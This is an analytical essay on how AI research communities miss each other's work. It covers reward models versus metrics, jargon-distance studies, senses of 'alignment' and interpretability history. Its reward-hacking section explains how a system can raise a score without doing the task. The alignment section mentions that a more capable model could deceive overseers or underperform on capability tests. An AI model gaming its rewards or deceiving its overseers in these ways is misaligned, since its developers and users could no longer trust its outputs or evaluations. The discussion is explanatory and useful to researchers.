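Gehrmann's first experiment adds a metric to a reward-model benchmark. *M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models could pick the better of two translations, as judged by human translators' scores. The hard part of the test has 100 pairs for each direction between English and German or Chinese, and the two translations in each pair are similar in quality. Random guessing would get half of them right.

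The models did much worse on these pairs than on easy ones, and Gureja and colleagues called for "more sophisticated mechanisms". They had not tried a translation metric, but Gehrmann tried one called CometKiwi. Rei, Treviso and colleagues describe it in *CometKiwi* (2022), their entry to a competition on estimating translation quality. The metric has 550 million parameters, while Aya Expanse, one of the competing models, has 32 billion.

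The first three rows of the table are Gehrmann's comparison, and the others come from Gureja and colleagues' full results. All figures are percentages of pairs judged correctly.

| Model | German to English | English to German | Chinese to English | English to Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CometKiwi | 59 | 68 | 59 | 86 | 68.0 |
| GPT-4o | 71 | 61 | 77 | 80 | 72.3 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | 62 | 69 | 76 | 79 | 71.5 |
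| Eurus RM 7B | 59 | 61 | 74 | 82 | 69.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.5 | 66 | 52 | 85 | 65.1 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | 57 | 61 | 56 | 86 | 65.0 |

CometKiwi beats GPT-4o by six points on translations from English into Chinese and nearly ties with Aya Expanse on translations into German, but it clearly loses on translations into English. Gehrmann concludes that the mechanisms Gureja and colleagues wanted already exist, at least for translations into languages other than English.

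The win is less impressive in the full results, where Tülu 2 13B DPO also scores 86 into Chinese, and Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B both score 85. CometKiwi still has the highest average of any model for the two directions out of English, at 77%, but Gemma 2 9B is only 1.5 points behind.

With 100 pairs per direction, chance can affect the results considerably. If the two models' errors were independent, the six-point gap between CometKiwi and GPT-4o would have a standard error of about five points. The 18-point gap from Chinese into English is nearly three standard errors, so the clearest difference between the two models is in a direction where the metric, CometKiwi, did worse.

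GPT-4o and Aya Expanse are also general-purpose models that choose a translation when prompted. Gureja and colleagues call them "generative reward models" because developers can use their choices as feedback, but they were not trained mainly to score text. Eurus RM 7B is a reward model in the stricter sense, and it averages one point higher than CometKiwi.

CometKiwi may have had an advantage on this test. The pairs come from the 2020 and 2021 test sets of WMT, an annual translation conference, and CometKiwi was a WMT entry in 2022. If its training data included ratings of the same translations, it was trained on some of the answers. Gehrmann's account of the experiment doesn't mention a check for this overlap.

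However, a better metric than CometKiwi was available. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) reports that the correlation with human judgements was up to 10 points higher for CometKiwi's successor. The benchmark also used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so newer models on both sides could change the result.

### Checking summaries against their sources

In the second experiment, Gehrmann tested several language models on *SEAHORSE* (2023), a metrics benchmark of about 96,000 summaries in six languages, with human ratings of their quality. One question for the raters was whether everything in the summary is attributable to the source article. Gehrmann gave the models the same instructions as the raters and asked for a yes-or-no answer. He compared the models with a metric that the benchmark's creators had trained on SEAHORSE ratings.

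| Scorer | Correlation with human ratings | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Metric trained on SEAHORSE | 0.59 | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.50 | 73.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.48 | 73.8% |
| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 73.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 70.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.45 | 70.1% |
| Inference model, no SEAHORSE training | 0.43 | not given |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | 72.1% |
| ROUGE-L (word overlap) | 0.13 | not given |

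The trained metric has the highest correlation, but it may not have been tested on the same examples as the language models. Gehrmann couldn't obtain all the articles, so he ran the language models on 7,793 of the 18,330 test examples. His figures for the trained metric, the inference model and ROUGE-L are identical to those that SEAHORSE reports for its whole test set, so he may have taken them from there.

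The answer format probably favours the metric as well. SEAHORSE evaluates the metric with measures that need no cut-off between yes and no, which implies that it gives a graded score, while the language models could only answer yes or no. A graded score usually correlates better because it keeps information about the scorer's confidence. If the metric's scores and the raters' underlying opinions both followed a bell curve, with the line between yes and no in the middle, forcing the metric to answer yes or no would lower its correlation from 0.59 to about 0.53. The real loss depends on how its scores are distributed.

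The human ratings are noisy. Two raters gave the same answer to the attribution question 73% of the time, and the language models agreed with the raters about as often. Corrected for chance, the raters' agreement was 0.47, which for yes-or-no answers is roughly comparable to a correlation. The trained metric matches a human rater better than another human would.

The metric may have done better partly by learning these raters' particular habits, but probably not entirely, because it also worked on other data. On mFACE, a separate collection of summaries in 45 languages, its correlation for attribution was 0.52, the same as that of a model trained on mFACE itself.

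The inference model, which predicts whether one statement follows from another, is the fairest comparison for the language models because it also had no SEAHORSE training. All but one of the language models beat it, so the metric's advantage seems to come mainly from training on thousands of relevant human ratings. Gehrmann considers it unclear whether prompted models have caught up with dedicated metrics, and notes that Huang and colleagues found the opposite in a similar comparison.

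### Has each field missed useful work?

The experiments support a limited version of Gehrmann's claim, which is that reward-model researchers could use some of the models and data that metrics researchers have produced. M-RewardBench should have included a small translation metric among its baselines. SEAHORSE's ratings are also worth examining for anyone building a reward model for summaries. MetaMetrics, a method that combines several metrics, has scored highly in a translation-metrics competition and on a reward-model leaderboard, though it used different models for each.

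But the experiments don't show that these omissions are connected to the citation gap. Gureja and colleagues took their translation pairs from MAPLE, a dataset of human preferences between machine translations, so they knew at least some of the research on judging translations. They may have left out metrics because their subject was reward models, not because they hadn't read the other literature.

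Gehrmann also chose two specialised tasks where good metrics already existed. These tasks cannot show how often reward-model research would benefit from metrics in general, and most reward models have to judge many kinds of answer that no specialised metric covers. Neither experiment tests what researchers who study metrics have missed by ignoring reward models. Gehrmann also did not train a language model on the better scores, so the work does not show whether the missed metrics would have produced better systems. A search for the paper's title found no published replies, although follow-up work may exist under other titles.

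### Different names for similar methods

Gehrmann argues that the fields have developed separate vocabularies for the same methods. He gives no glossary, but his survey contains several close matches.

| In reward-model research | In evaluation research | Shared idea |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-model benchmark | Meta-evaluation | Testing how well a scorer agrees with people |
| AI feedback | LLM-as-a-judge | Asking a language model to assess an output |
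| Rubric | Fine-grained assessment | Scoring separate aspects of quality |
| Implicit reward | Perplexity, model probability | Using the probability of a text as a sign of its quality |

The terms are not all exact synonyms. An implicit reward, for instance, compares the probabilities that two models give to the same text, while perplexity uses the probability from only one. Researchers who search only for their own field's term could still miss closely related work.

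### Reward hacking and other repeated problems

Both fields have also run into the same problems, especially reward hacking, which means raising the score without doing the intended task. Suppose the human summary of an article is "The council rejected the new stadium", and a metric scores other summaries by the share of its distinct words they contain. The string "stadium new rejected council the" contains all five and scores 100%, while "Councillors voted against the stadium plan", a good summary, contains only two and scores 40%.

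A flaw like this does limited damage in evaluation, because few systems would produce such a string by accident. It can do more damage in training, because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scores well. If the system produces a jumble of the right words, training will push it to produce more like it. Early text generators learned to write relevant words in sentences that weren't fluent. Researchers responded by mixing in ordinary next-word training, adding hand-written rewards for other qualities, and later switching to metrics that compare meaning.

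Gehrmann cites research showing that learned reward models or LLM judges may give higher scores to answers that are longer, confidently worded or attractively styled, and that the order of two answers can affect which one scores higher. A language model trained on such scores can raise them by writing longer or more confident answers that are no more accurate. Metrics researchers had met a similar problem in 2019, when Simeng Sun and colleagues examined how length distorts comparisons between summarisation systems.

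These repetitions do not necessarily mean that reward-model researchers overlooked earlier warnings. Christiano and John Schulman, who worked on InstructGPT, already knew about reward hacking because they had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which described it in 2016. They may have missed some remedies tried in text generation, but reward hacking could also keep returning because it is hard to prevent.

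Evaluating reward models is another shared difficulty. Kim, Kang and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, report that scores on existing reward-model benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of the language models trained on those rewards. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, also describe the relationship between a reward model's accuracy and the trained model's performance as under-explored. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* addresses the problem by running the full training process and checking which benchmark measures best predict the result.

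Gehrmann thinks methods from metrics research could help, especially calibration checks, which test whether the size of a score means what it should. Most reward-model benchmarks only count how often the better answer gets the higher score. A reward model that scores the better answer 0.1 points higher gets the same credit as one that scores it 10 points higher, but the two would send very different signals during training.

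However, his explanation of what the benchmarks lack is confusing. He distinguishes segment-level tests, which measure whether a scorer ranks individual outputs correctly, from system-level tests, which measure whether it ranks whole systems correctly. He then says reward-model benchmarks are closer to system-level tests, although choosing between two answers to one prompt fits his definition of a segment-level test. The point about calibration doesn't depend on this distinction.

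### Reasons to keep some distance

Gehrmann wants the fields to share methods and test new scorers on both kinds of benchmark, but not to merge, partly because they need different definitions of quality. A metric is most useful when many organisations can apply it and understand the result. A reward model may have to reflect one company's rules about which requests to refuse, so a good one for that company could be a poor one for another.

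A second reason is Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a developer trained and evaluated a chatbot with the same score, and that score favoured long answers, the chatbot would seem to improve as its answers got longer. An independent metric would be more likely to expose the problem. This is a good reason to use different scorers in training and evaluation, preferably with different weaknesses. But one team could build both scorers, so it is not a reason to avoid reading or citing the other field.

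His third reason applies more directly to research communities. If everyone adopted the same few benchmarks, developers might tailor their systems to those tests without making them better at anything else, and new methods that didn't suit the tests might never get a fair evaluation. Gehrmann calls this risk a "monoculture".

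## Evidence from vocabulary: shared words, different meanings

Gehrmann's paired terms for reward models and metrics suggest that researchers may miss related work because of vocabulary. They may use several words for one thing, as in his examples, or one word for several things, as with "alignment". Studies of scholarly language find that fields further apart in the citation network tend to share less vocabulary, and that papers with many specialised words are cited by a narrower range of fields. It is much less clear whether vocabulary causes the separation, and no study appears to have tested this for AI communities.

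### Which problem is harder to notice

Having several terms for one thing mainly makes papers harder to find. Suppose 60 papers about models that score summaries use the term "reward model" and 40 use "learned metric". A keyword search for "reward model" finds the 60 and gives no sign that the other 40 exist. Search engines that compare meanings will find some of the 40, but the researcher still can't tell how many are missing.

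When one word has several meanings, a search for it also returns irrelevant papers, which readers can easily spot and discard if the meanings are far apart. In machine translation, for example, "alignment" can mean matching the words of a sentence to the words of its translation, which nobody would confuse with controlling AI. Close meanings are more likely to mislead, because a reader can finish a paper without realising that its authors meant something else. Readers therefore have more trouble detecting a shared word with similar meanings than detecting synonyms, which are the harder case for search engines.

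Misunderstandings may also be harder to correct when two communities use the same word for different things. Koçak and Puranam (2022), in *Separated by a Common Language*, simulated agents that start with different codes and must develop a common one. The agents had more difficulty unlearning their old codes than learning new ones. They struggled most when they attached the same labels to different things, especially if they had developed their codes while doing different tasks. Two research communities that use one term for different problems are in a similar position, although researchers can also define their terms.

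### Jargon distance

*Finding Cultural Holes* (Vilhena, Foster and colleagues, 2014) introduced jargon distance, a measure of how poorly one field's vocabulary works for readers from another field. The measure treats each field as having a codebook that gives short codes to common words and long codes to rare ones. In the most efficient codebook, a word that makes up a fraction p of the text has a code log₂(1/p) bits long, so a word that makes up half the text needs 1 bit and a word that makes up a quarter needs 2.

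Take two invented fields that use only three words:

| Word | Share of A's text | Share of B's text | Bits in A's code | Bits in B's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| model | 50% | 25% | 1 | 2 |
| reward | 25% | 25% | 2 | 2 |
| harm | 25% | 50% | 2 | 1 |

A writer in A who uses A's own code needs (0.50 × 1) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.25 × 2) = 1.5 bits per word on average. This is the entropy of A's vocabulary. If the reader has only B's codebook, the same text costs (0.50 × 2) + (0.25 × 2) + (0.25 × 1) = 1.75 bits per word, which is the cross entropy. Then:

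efficiency from A to B = entropy / cross entropy = 1.5 / 1.75 = 0.86

An efficiency of 1 means that the two fields use every word equally often, and lower values mean that communication is harder. The jargon distance is 1 minus the efficiency, here 0.14. In *Delineating Knowledge Domains in the Scientific Literature Using Visual Information*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2019) mistakenly call the efficiency itself the jargon distance and write that a small value means efficient communication, when it means inefficient communication.

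The result can depend on which field is writing and which is reading. Suppose a third field, C, uses "model" and "harm" equally often and never uses "reward". A text from C takes 1 bit per word in C's code and 1.5 in A's, so the efficiency from C to A is 0.67. From A to C, it is zero, because C's codebook has no entry for "reward" and the code length is infinite. Researchers have to give unseen words a small probability to avoid this.

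Jargon distance cannot detect when two fields use the same word with different meanings. If they both used "alignment" equally often for unrelated things, the word would add nothing to the distance between them. Synonyms increase the distance, but so does any difference in subject matter. A large distance therefore doesn't show that two fields have different names for the same ideas.

### Where vocabulary and citations part ways

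Vilhena and colleagues applied the measure to papers in JSTOR, an archive made up mostly of journals. They identified fields from citation patterns and then compared the phrases in the full text of each field's papers. They found that efficiency generally falls as fields get further apart in the citation network, but the rate of decline varies. Jargon fragments the ecological sciences, while the social sciences are relatively integrated. Two pairs of fields can therefore be equally far apart in citations but differ a good deal in how well their researchers could read each other's papers.

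The method defines fields by citations, so if two groups cited each other heavily but used different terms, it would probably place them in one field and miss the difference. JSTOR also contains few of the conference papers that AI researchers publish, so the results provide little direct evidence about AI.

Yang and colleagues used arXiv, which covers AI much better, and added figures as a third kind of evidence. They sorted about 5 million figures from papers posted through 2017 into visual types and compared how often each field used each type. Visual distance between fields correlated with citation distance at 0.71 and with jargon distance at 0.53. NLP was close to the rest of computer science in citations but differed visually because its papers contain far more tables. A community can evidently keep its own habits of presentation while staying well connected by citations, and the same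 may be true of its vocabulary.

### New words and new senses of old words

The largest of these studies also deals with the problem of shared words. Lucy, Dodge and colleagues (2022), in *Words as Gatekeepers*, analysed 12 million English abstracts from 2000 to 2019, divided into 293 subfields. They scored how strongly each word is associated with each subfield:

score = log(word's share of the subfield's text / its share of all text) / −log(probability that a random word of text is this word in this subfield)

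A score of 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. Suppose a subfield supplies 1% of all text, and a word makes up 0.1% of that subfield's text but only 0.01% of text overall. The word is ten times as common in the subfield as it is overall, and its score is log(10) / −log(0.00001) = 0.2. Lucy and colleagues count any word scoring above 0.1 as jargon. The top words for NLP are "nlp", "corpora", "treebank", "disambiguation" and "corpus", which all score between 0.39 and 0.41.

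Lucy and colleagues then looked for old words with new senses. A language model suggested five substitutes for each sampled occurrence of a common word, and an algorithm grouped the substitutes that tended to appear together. Each group represents one sense. The best substitute for "bias" was "skew" in statistics, "charge" in optoelectronics, "preference" in cognitive psychology and "error" in climatology. They checked the method against words that Wiktionary marks as having a special meaning in some subject. Scoring senses recovered more of these words than scoring whole words did.

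Biology has very distinctive words, while subfields in mathematics and technology, physics and economics often give common words a specialised meaning. AI does the latter, so outsiders may find its papers easy to read but misunderstand them. Subfields with many distinctive words are not especially likely to have many specialised meanings for common ones, and a study that counted only distinctive words would miss much of the jargon in AI.

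Computer scientists use noticeably less jargon in general journals such as *Nature* and *Science* than in specialist ones, and they reduce it more than medical researchers and biologists do. At least part of the barrier is therefore writing style, though papers in general journals may also cover less specialised topics.

### Jargon and citations from other fields

Lucy and colleagues used regressions to relate the share of jargon in a paper's abstract to how many citations the paper received over the next five years and how widely those citations were spread across subfields. The index of spread is higher when more subfields cite the paper, when the citations are divided more evenly among them, and when those subfields differ more from each other.

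The table converts some of their coefficients into the change associated with a ten-percentage-point increase in jargon, which means ten more specialised words in a 100-word abstract.

| Field | Citations, special words | Citations, special senses | Spread, special words | Spread, special senses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | −8% | +7% | −0.012 | −0.011 |
| Mathematics | +13% | +15% | −0.015 | −0.011 |
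| Psychology | +3% | +44% | −0.011 | −0.006 |
| Philosophy | −9% | +24% | −0.003 | +0.006 |

Jargon has no consistent relation to the number of citations, but it nearly always goes with a narrower spread of citations. Special words are significantly associated with a narrower spread in all 19 fields, and special senses in 13. Philosophy is the only field where special senses are significantly associated with a wider spread. In computer science, papers with more special senses receive more citations, though from a narrower range of subfields, so an author who wants to be cited has little reason to avoid such language.

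A drop of 0.012 in the index is equivalent to losing at least three or four citing subfields, which is a lot for a typical paper. Each citing subfield can add at most 1/293, or 0.0034, to the index if the balance among subfields stays the same. This comparison assumes that the regressions used the index and the jargon shares without rescaling them. Lucy and colleagues also point out that the coefficients for different fields are not strictly comparable.

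They say clearly that the relation is not necessarily causal. A paper on a narrow technical question needs more specialised words and interests fewer outsiders, so it would have a narrower spread even if every reader understood it. The regressions control for the paper's date, length, authors, references and venue, but not for how specialised its question is. Comparing papers on the same question, some with plain abstracts and some with technical ones, would be more convincing.

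The results on spread also leave out the most isolated papers, because they cover only abstracts cited by at least two subfields. About 35% of the computer science abstracts in the citation analysis appear in the spread analysis. If jargon helps confine a paper to a single subfield, most of that effect would not show up in these results.

The subfield labels are a weak point for AI in particular. Fewer than two-thirds of the articles from ACL, the main NLP conference, are labeled "natural language processing", and the most common label for ICML papers is "mathematics". The method also scores single words, while many important AI terms are phrases, such as "reward model". The data end in 2019, before most AI safety papers were written.

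### Three meanings of "AI alignment"

"AI alignment" is probably the best-known shared term in the field. Jha and colleagues distinguish three meanings by asking what researchers want to align, and with what.

| Meaning | What should be aligned | With what | An AI system is misaligned if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reliability | Behaviour that can be measured on a task | The developer's intentions | it does the task less well than it could |
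| Social judiciousness | Systems in use, in their social setting | An outside moral standard | it creates or worsens harmful social trends |
| Takeover avoidance | The goals of future, highly capable systems | Goals that don't lead to a takeover | it pursues undesirable effects in the real world |

A recommender system that maximises clicks, as its designers intended, is aligned in the task sense but misaligned in the social sense if it makes people addicted or polarised. It may have no bearing on the risk of an AI takeover.

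Their central example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Reducing it improves task reliability, since users want correct answers, and usually improves social judiciousness too, because the model spreads less misinformation. But someone worried about an AI takeover might object that reducing hallucination makes the system more competent without making its goals any safer. A model with a more accurate picture of its own situation could be better at deceiving its overseers or deliberately underperforming on tests of dangerous abilities.

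The worry has more force if developers reduce hallucination by giving a model more accurate knowledge about the world and itself. Training it to admit when it doesn't know something need not make it much better at anything dangerous. Jha and colleagues also cite OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, which hallucinated more than GPT-4.5 on one test, as an example of progress on tasks such as mathematics coming with more hallucination. They leave the size of the trade-off to future experiments and report no measurements of their own.

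This ambiguity could affect audits. The EU AI Act refers to "alignment with human intent", but its discussion of auditing doesn't separate the three meanings. An official who asked for an alignment audit might receive a test for demographic bias or a test of whether the model can copy itself to another computer. Both are reasonable tests, but the official couldn't infer the result of one from the other.

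Jha and colleagues didn't count how often researchers use each meaning, so it is unknown how far the meanings follow the boundaries between communities. They also acknowledge that people who raise social concerns often don't use the word "alignment". In some of what they classify as social judiciousness, ethics researchers may therefore be discussing similar questions in different words, such as "fairness" or "accountability". "Bidirectional alignment", which also involves people adapting to AI, doesn't fit well into any of their three categories.

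### Network science and graph learning

In another part of AI, the greater problem may be different terms for the same concepts. Network science and deep graph learning both study networks. Network scientists build explicit models of how networks form and behave, while graph learning researchers train neural networks to make predictions from network data. In *Deep Graph Learning will stall without Network Science*, Blöcker, Rosvall and colleagues (2026) argue that the two fields work largely independently and sometimes use different terms for the same concepts. Network scientists with a background in physics talk about "statistical ensembles" and "generating functions", which most machine learning researchers have never had to learn.

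The paper doesn't list matching terms, but its technical sections suggest some. Graph learning researchers use "pooling" to mean merging nodes into clusters to simplify a network, while network scientists use "community detection" to mean finding clusters of closely connected nodes. The two overlap, but pooling is meant to help with a prediction and community detection is meant to reveal structure.

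One result shows what a shared toolkit can offer. Many graph neural networks include self-loops, links from a node to itself, so that the node's own features count in the calculation. Researchers used generating functions to prove that self-loops can make those features less influential in a two-layer network, although one would expect the opposite.

This is a position paper, and its account of the terminology rests on the authors' experience. Two of them, Martin Rosvall and Jevin West, helped develop jargon distance, but the paper doesn't apply it to the two fields. Blöcker and colleagues also describe publishing incentives as a barrier. They point out that network scientists publish mainly in journals and graph learning researchers at conferences, and that young academics need publications in the venues their own field respects. Those incentives would keep the fields apart even if researchers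 agreed on every term.

### Does separation change vocabulary, or vocabulary cause separation?

Three explanations are possible. Groups that rarely meet may develop different terms. Different terms may stop groups from finding and understanding each other's work. Or the groups may work on different problems, which would lead them to use different terms and read different papers without either difference causing the other.

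The last explanation, that fields divide their writing differently among the same subjects, can have a large effect. Suppose two fields both study robots and text, and use the same words for each. Both use "torque" and "joint" equally often when writing about robots, and "token" and "parse" equally often when writing about text, so researchers in either field could easily read the other's papers. But if robots make up 80% of the first field's writing and 20% of the second's, the efficiency of communication between them is only 0.59, although it is 1 for either subject alone.

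Evidence over time could help to separate the explanations, provided it compared papers on the same problem.

| Explanation | What should change first | What papers on the same problem should show |
|---|---|---|
| Separation changes vocabulary | Joint papers and citations become rarer | Terms drift apart afterwards |
| Vocabulary causes separation | Terms drift apart | Citations become rarer afterwards |
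| Different problems cause both | The groups' choice of problems | Little difference in terms or citations |

The closest existing study followed managers in a company, not researchers. Tasselli, Zappa and Lomi (2020), in *Bridging Cultural Holes in Organizations*, found that managers who interacted within a formal unit tended to develop similar vocabularies over time. Between units, managers who already had similar vocabularies were more likely to form a connection later. If research communities work the same way, contact shapes the language inside each community, and a shared language helps people make contact across the boundary. The boundary could then reinforce itself, because communities with different vocabularies would be less likely to make contact. However, managers in one company have an employer that can tell them to work together, and the study did not examine joint papers or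 citations.

There is laboratory evidence that contact affects language. *Team talk* reports a network experiment in which teams moved from everyday speech to shared jargon as they became more efficient. Teams were more likely to settle on common jargon when members communicated often, and less likely when communication was concentrated in one member. A few bridge authors might therefore not be enough to give two fields a common vocabulary, even if information passes through them. However, the experiment studied small teams solving a set task, so its results may not apply to research fields.

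More contact could also have a drawback. *Social Centralization and Semantic Collapse* (2020) uses information theory to argue that denser social ties reduce cultural variety. The total information in two groups' cultures is the sum of what each contains, minus what they share. If each group has 10 bits and they share 4, the total is 16. If contact raises the shared part to 8 and nothing else changes, the total falls to 12. On this account, connecting separate groups produces new combinations at first but leaves fewer ideas to combine later. The calculation doesn't show whether the lost variety was useful, and some variety, such as having two names for the same method, has little value.

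No comparable study of AI communities seems to exist, but the methods for one do. *Using text analysis to quantify the similarity and evolution of scientific disciplines* (2017) defines two distances between fields, one based on citations and the other on language. The language distance depends only on the papers of the two fields being compared, so it wouldn't change over time just because another field had grown.

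Yang and colleagues found that neural network diagrams revealed the spread of neural networks earlier than citation counts did, because citations take years to build up. For the same reason, a study that compared the words in new papers with the citations those papers later received could make vocabulary appear to change first, even if both changed together. Using each paper's own reference list would avoid this, since authors choose their words and references at about the same time.

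According to Jha and colleagues, the phrase "AI alignment" first appeared around 2016 among researchers concerned with a takeover, and others adopted it over the following years with broader meanings. This is only one term, but it spread between communities before its meanings multiplied, which would have been unlikely without contact between them. Paul Christiano, one of the early users Jha and colleagues cite, also co-wrote the InstructGPT paper, their most prominent example of the task sense, so at least some of the divergence came from people who knew both meanings and were working on a different problem.

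## Case histories: findings that crossed late and findings that crossed quickly

A finding has failed to cross between two communities if four things are true: an earlier result existed, it was relevant to the later work, the later researchers did not use it, and this harmed their work, for example by wasting effort or leading to a wrong conclusion. None of the cases below clearly meets all four conditions. Interpretability comes closest. NLP researchers complained that newcomers from AI safety were rediscovering their methods, but nobody has measured the harm.

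The last two conditions are the hardest to establish. A missing citation doesn't prove that researchers missed a result. Rediscovering a result may also take very little effort, and it can serve as an independent check on the first finding. Gehrmann, for example, found an omission when comparing reward models and metrics but did not measure any resulting harm.

### Two interpretability communities

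In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe how two groups came to study the inner workings of language models separately. By 2016, NLP researchers were publishing analyses of what neural networks had learned about linguistic structure. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and ACL added a conference track for interpretability in 2020.

The other group began in computer vision. In 2020, Chris Olah and colleagues at OpenAI started a series of blog posts in which they tried to explain image networks in terms of their neurons and the weights between them. Olah called this "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish it from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Many researchers distrusted saliency maps, and a senior colleague at Google Brain had dismissed all interpretability research because of them.

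The contrast made sense in vision, but NLP researchers had never relied mainly on saliency maps. Few people in machine learning would have noticed this, because the field paid much more attention to vision than to language. At ICML 2020, over three times as many papers cited the vision conference CVPR as cited any ACL conference.

In 2021 researchers from the original project, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models, and their aims and methods now overlapped with those of the NLP group. Many people joined them from outside NLP, or outside machine learning, because they believed that language models posed an existential risk and that understanding the models could reduce it. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and chat servers, or at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing, in case the results sped up the development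 of dangerous capabilities.

Many NLP researchers therefore didn't know the mechanistic interpretability community existed, and members of that community may have mistaken the NLP researchers' silence for a lack of interest. Popular guides for newcomers made this worse by often starting the history of language-model research in 2021 or 2022.

### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four ways in which researchers use the word:

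| Meaning | Research is mechanistic if |
|---|---|
| Narrow technical | it identifies causal mechanisms inside a model that help turn its input into its output |
| Broad technical | it describes anything inside a model, such as its weights or activations |
| Narrow cultural | it comes from the mechanistic community |
| Broad cultural | it is about interpreting AI models, especially language models |

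The standard example of the narrow technical meaning of "mechanistic" is the induction head. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in a text. When a language model reads "ABABA" and predicts "B", some of these heads work together to find an earlier "A" and identify what followed it. This explains the prediction causally, whereas a study that only found a neuron that tends to be active when the text repeats itself would be mechanistic in the broad technical sense. Some researchers want an even stricter definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output, which induction heads would not meet because they explain only one step.

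The cultural meanings of "mechanistic" lead to odd classifications. In a popular 2022 guide, Neel Nanda, a leading mechanistic researcher, counted the technique of activation patching as mechanistic but not the paper he credited for it. The NLP researcher Jacob Andreas wrote that the label seemed to be "mainly a distinction of the authors' social network".

### The methods said to have been rediscovered

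The mechanistic community began to publish at academic conferences around 2023, and NLP researchers complained on social media that some of the work was not new. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite six such posts. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, welcomed a paper on controlling language models through their internal representations, but objected that it ignored about five years of research. Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Shauli Ravfogel wrote that many claims in another post had appeared before, and he suspected that its main tool, an autoencoder, was unnecessary for many of them.

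Saphra and Wiegreffe also survey the older methods. The table lists the clearest counterparts.

| Method | What it does | Earlier work in NLP | Mechanistic work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing | Trains a small classifier to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal state | From 2016 | 2023–24 |
| Activation patching | Copies part of the internal state from one run of a model into another, to see whether the output changes | 2020 | 2022 |
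| Steering vectors | Adds a fixed direction to the internal state to push the output a certain way | 2022 | 2023 |
| Sparse features | Rewrites an internal state as a few active features that people can name | From 2018 | 2023 |
| Attention-head analysis | Works out what particular attention heads do | 2019 | 2022 |

Every row has a relevant earlier result, but it is less clear that the later researchers failed to use it. Nanda credited activation patching to a 2022 paper by Kevin Meng and colleagues, although two NLP teams had applied it in 2020. Belinkov co-wrote both the 2022 paper and one of the 2020 papers, so the technique had reached the mechanistic community, probably through him, but the 2020 teams did not get the credit.

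The 2022 work on induction heads went beyond earlier studies, which had described what single attention heads do, by explaining how pairs of them interact. NLP researchers were excited by it. Saphra and Wiegreffe name precedents for steering vectors and sparse features but don't check whether the later papers cited or used them. The two papers on steering vectors appeared a year apart, and both could have drawn on the word-vector arithmetic that NLP researchers had made popular in 2013.

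Some ideas travelled in the other direction. The logit lens, which shows what word a model would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer, first appeared in a 2020 LessWrong post. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite it alongside a 2022 NLP conference paper in the same line of work.

In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) summarise the mechanistic side's reply that its focus on detailed explanations gave deeper insight into how models behave, but they don't name anyone who made it. The reply defends induction heads well but probing less well, because a probe shows that information is present in a model, not how the model uses it. Researchers who want detailed explanations therefore have all the more reason to know what earlier users had learned about the limits of probes.

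### Whether the rediscovery cost anything

Probing is the best place to look for harm from citation silos, because NLP researchers had already found a serious flaw in the method. Suppose a probe reads a word's part of speech with 90% accuracy from a trained model and 88% from a model with random weights. Training the model accounts for only two points, and the probe learned most of the task itself, so the 90% is weak evidence that the model has learned grammar. In some early studies, random representations appeared to contain more information than trained ones. By 2019, NLP researchers had proposed controls for this problem.

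According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, newer probes and the sparse autoencoders used to find features face many of the old criticisms, including that they don't show what causes a model's behaviour. In 2024 some researchers called for causal tests of sparse autoencoders, as others had for probes in 2018 and 2021, which suggests that people had to learn the same lesson twice. However, Saphra and Wiegreffe give no example of a mechanistic result that turned out to be wrong because researchers had skipped a known control. They also note that mechanistic researchers tested their claims about attention heads causally more often than earlier researchers had, so the newcomers had applied the lesson in at least one area.

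Stephen Casper, an interpretability researcher who posts as scasper, argues that the AI safety community's work on polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things, created lasting confusion and insularity. He also argues that the community did a lot of unproductive work on toy problems because it failed to see that mechanistic interpretability amounts to program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs. He was replying to someone who thought that reframing known ideas could be useful, and he agreed in principle but not about these cases. His view is informed opinion rather than measurement, and it is hard to know what the same people would have achieved if they had read more widely.

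A fairly simple direct test would be to collect the mechanistic papers that use probes, count how many include a control with random weights, and rerun the other papers' experiments with that control. If the conclusions changed, all four conditions would be met. Repeating the analysis without the autoencoder could test Ravfogel's suspicion.

Saphra and Wiegreffe nevertheless conclude that the division leads to duplicated effort. They may well be right, but both have worked on NLP interpretability and cite their own papers among the precedents, so a historian from the mechanistic side might have chosen different examples.

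### Relations in 2025 and 2026

By 2024, many NLP researchers had started to call their own work mechanistic. Saphra and Wiegreffe attribute this partly to incentives, since the mechanistic community attracted students, grants and attention. A year later, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka wrote that academia had not broadly adopted the term. They found 23 Web of Science publications from 2024 that matched both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning", compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". Their search missed blog posts and papers that use mechanistic methods without the name. Both accounts could be correct, because a label can spread quickly among people who study language models and still be rare in academia as a whole.

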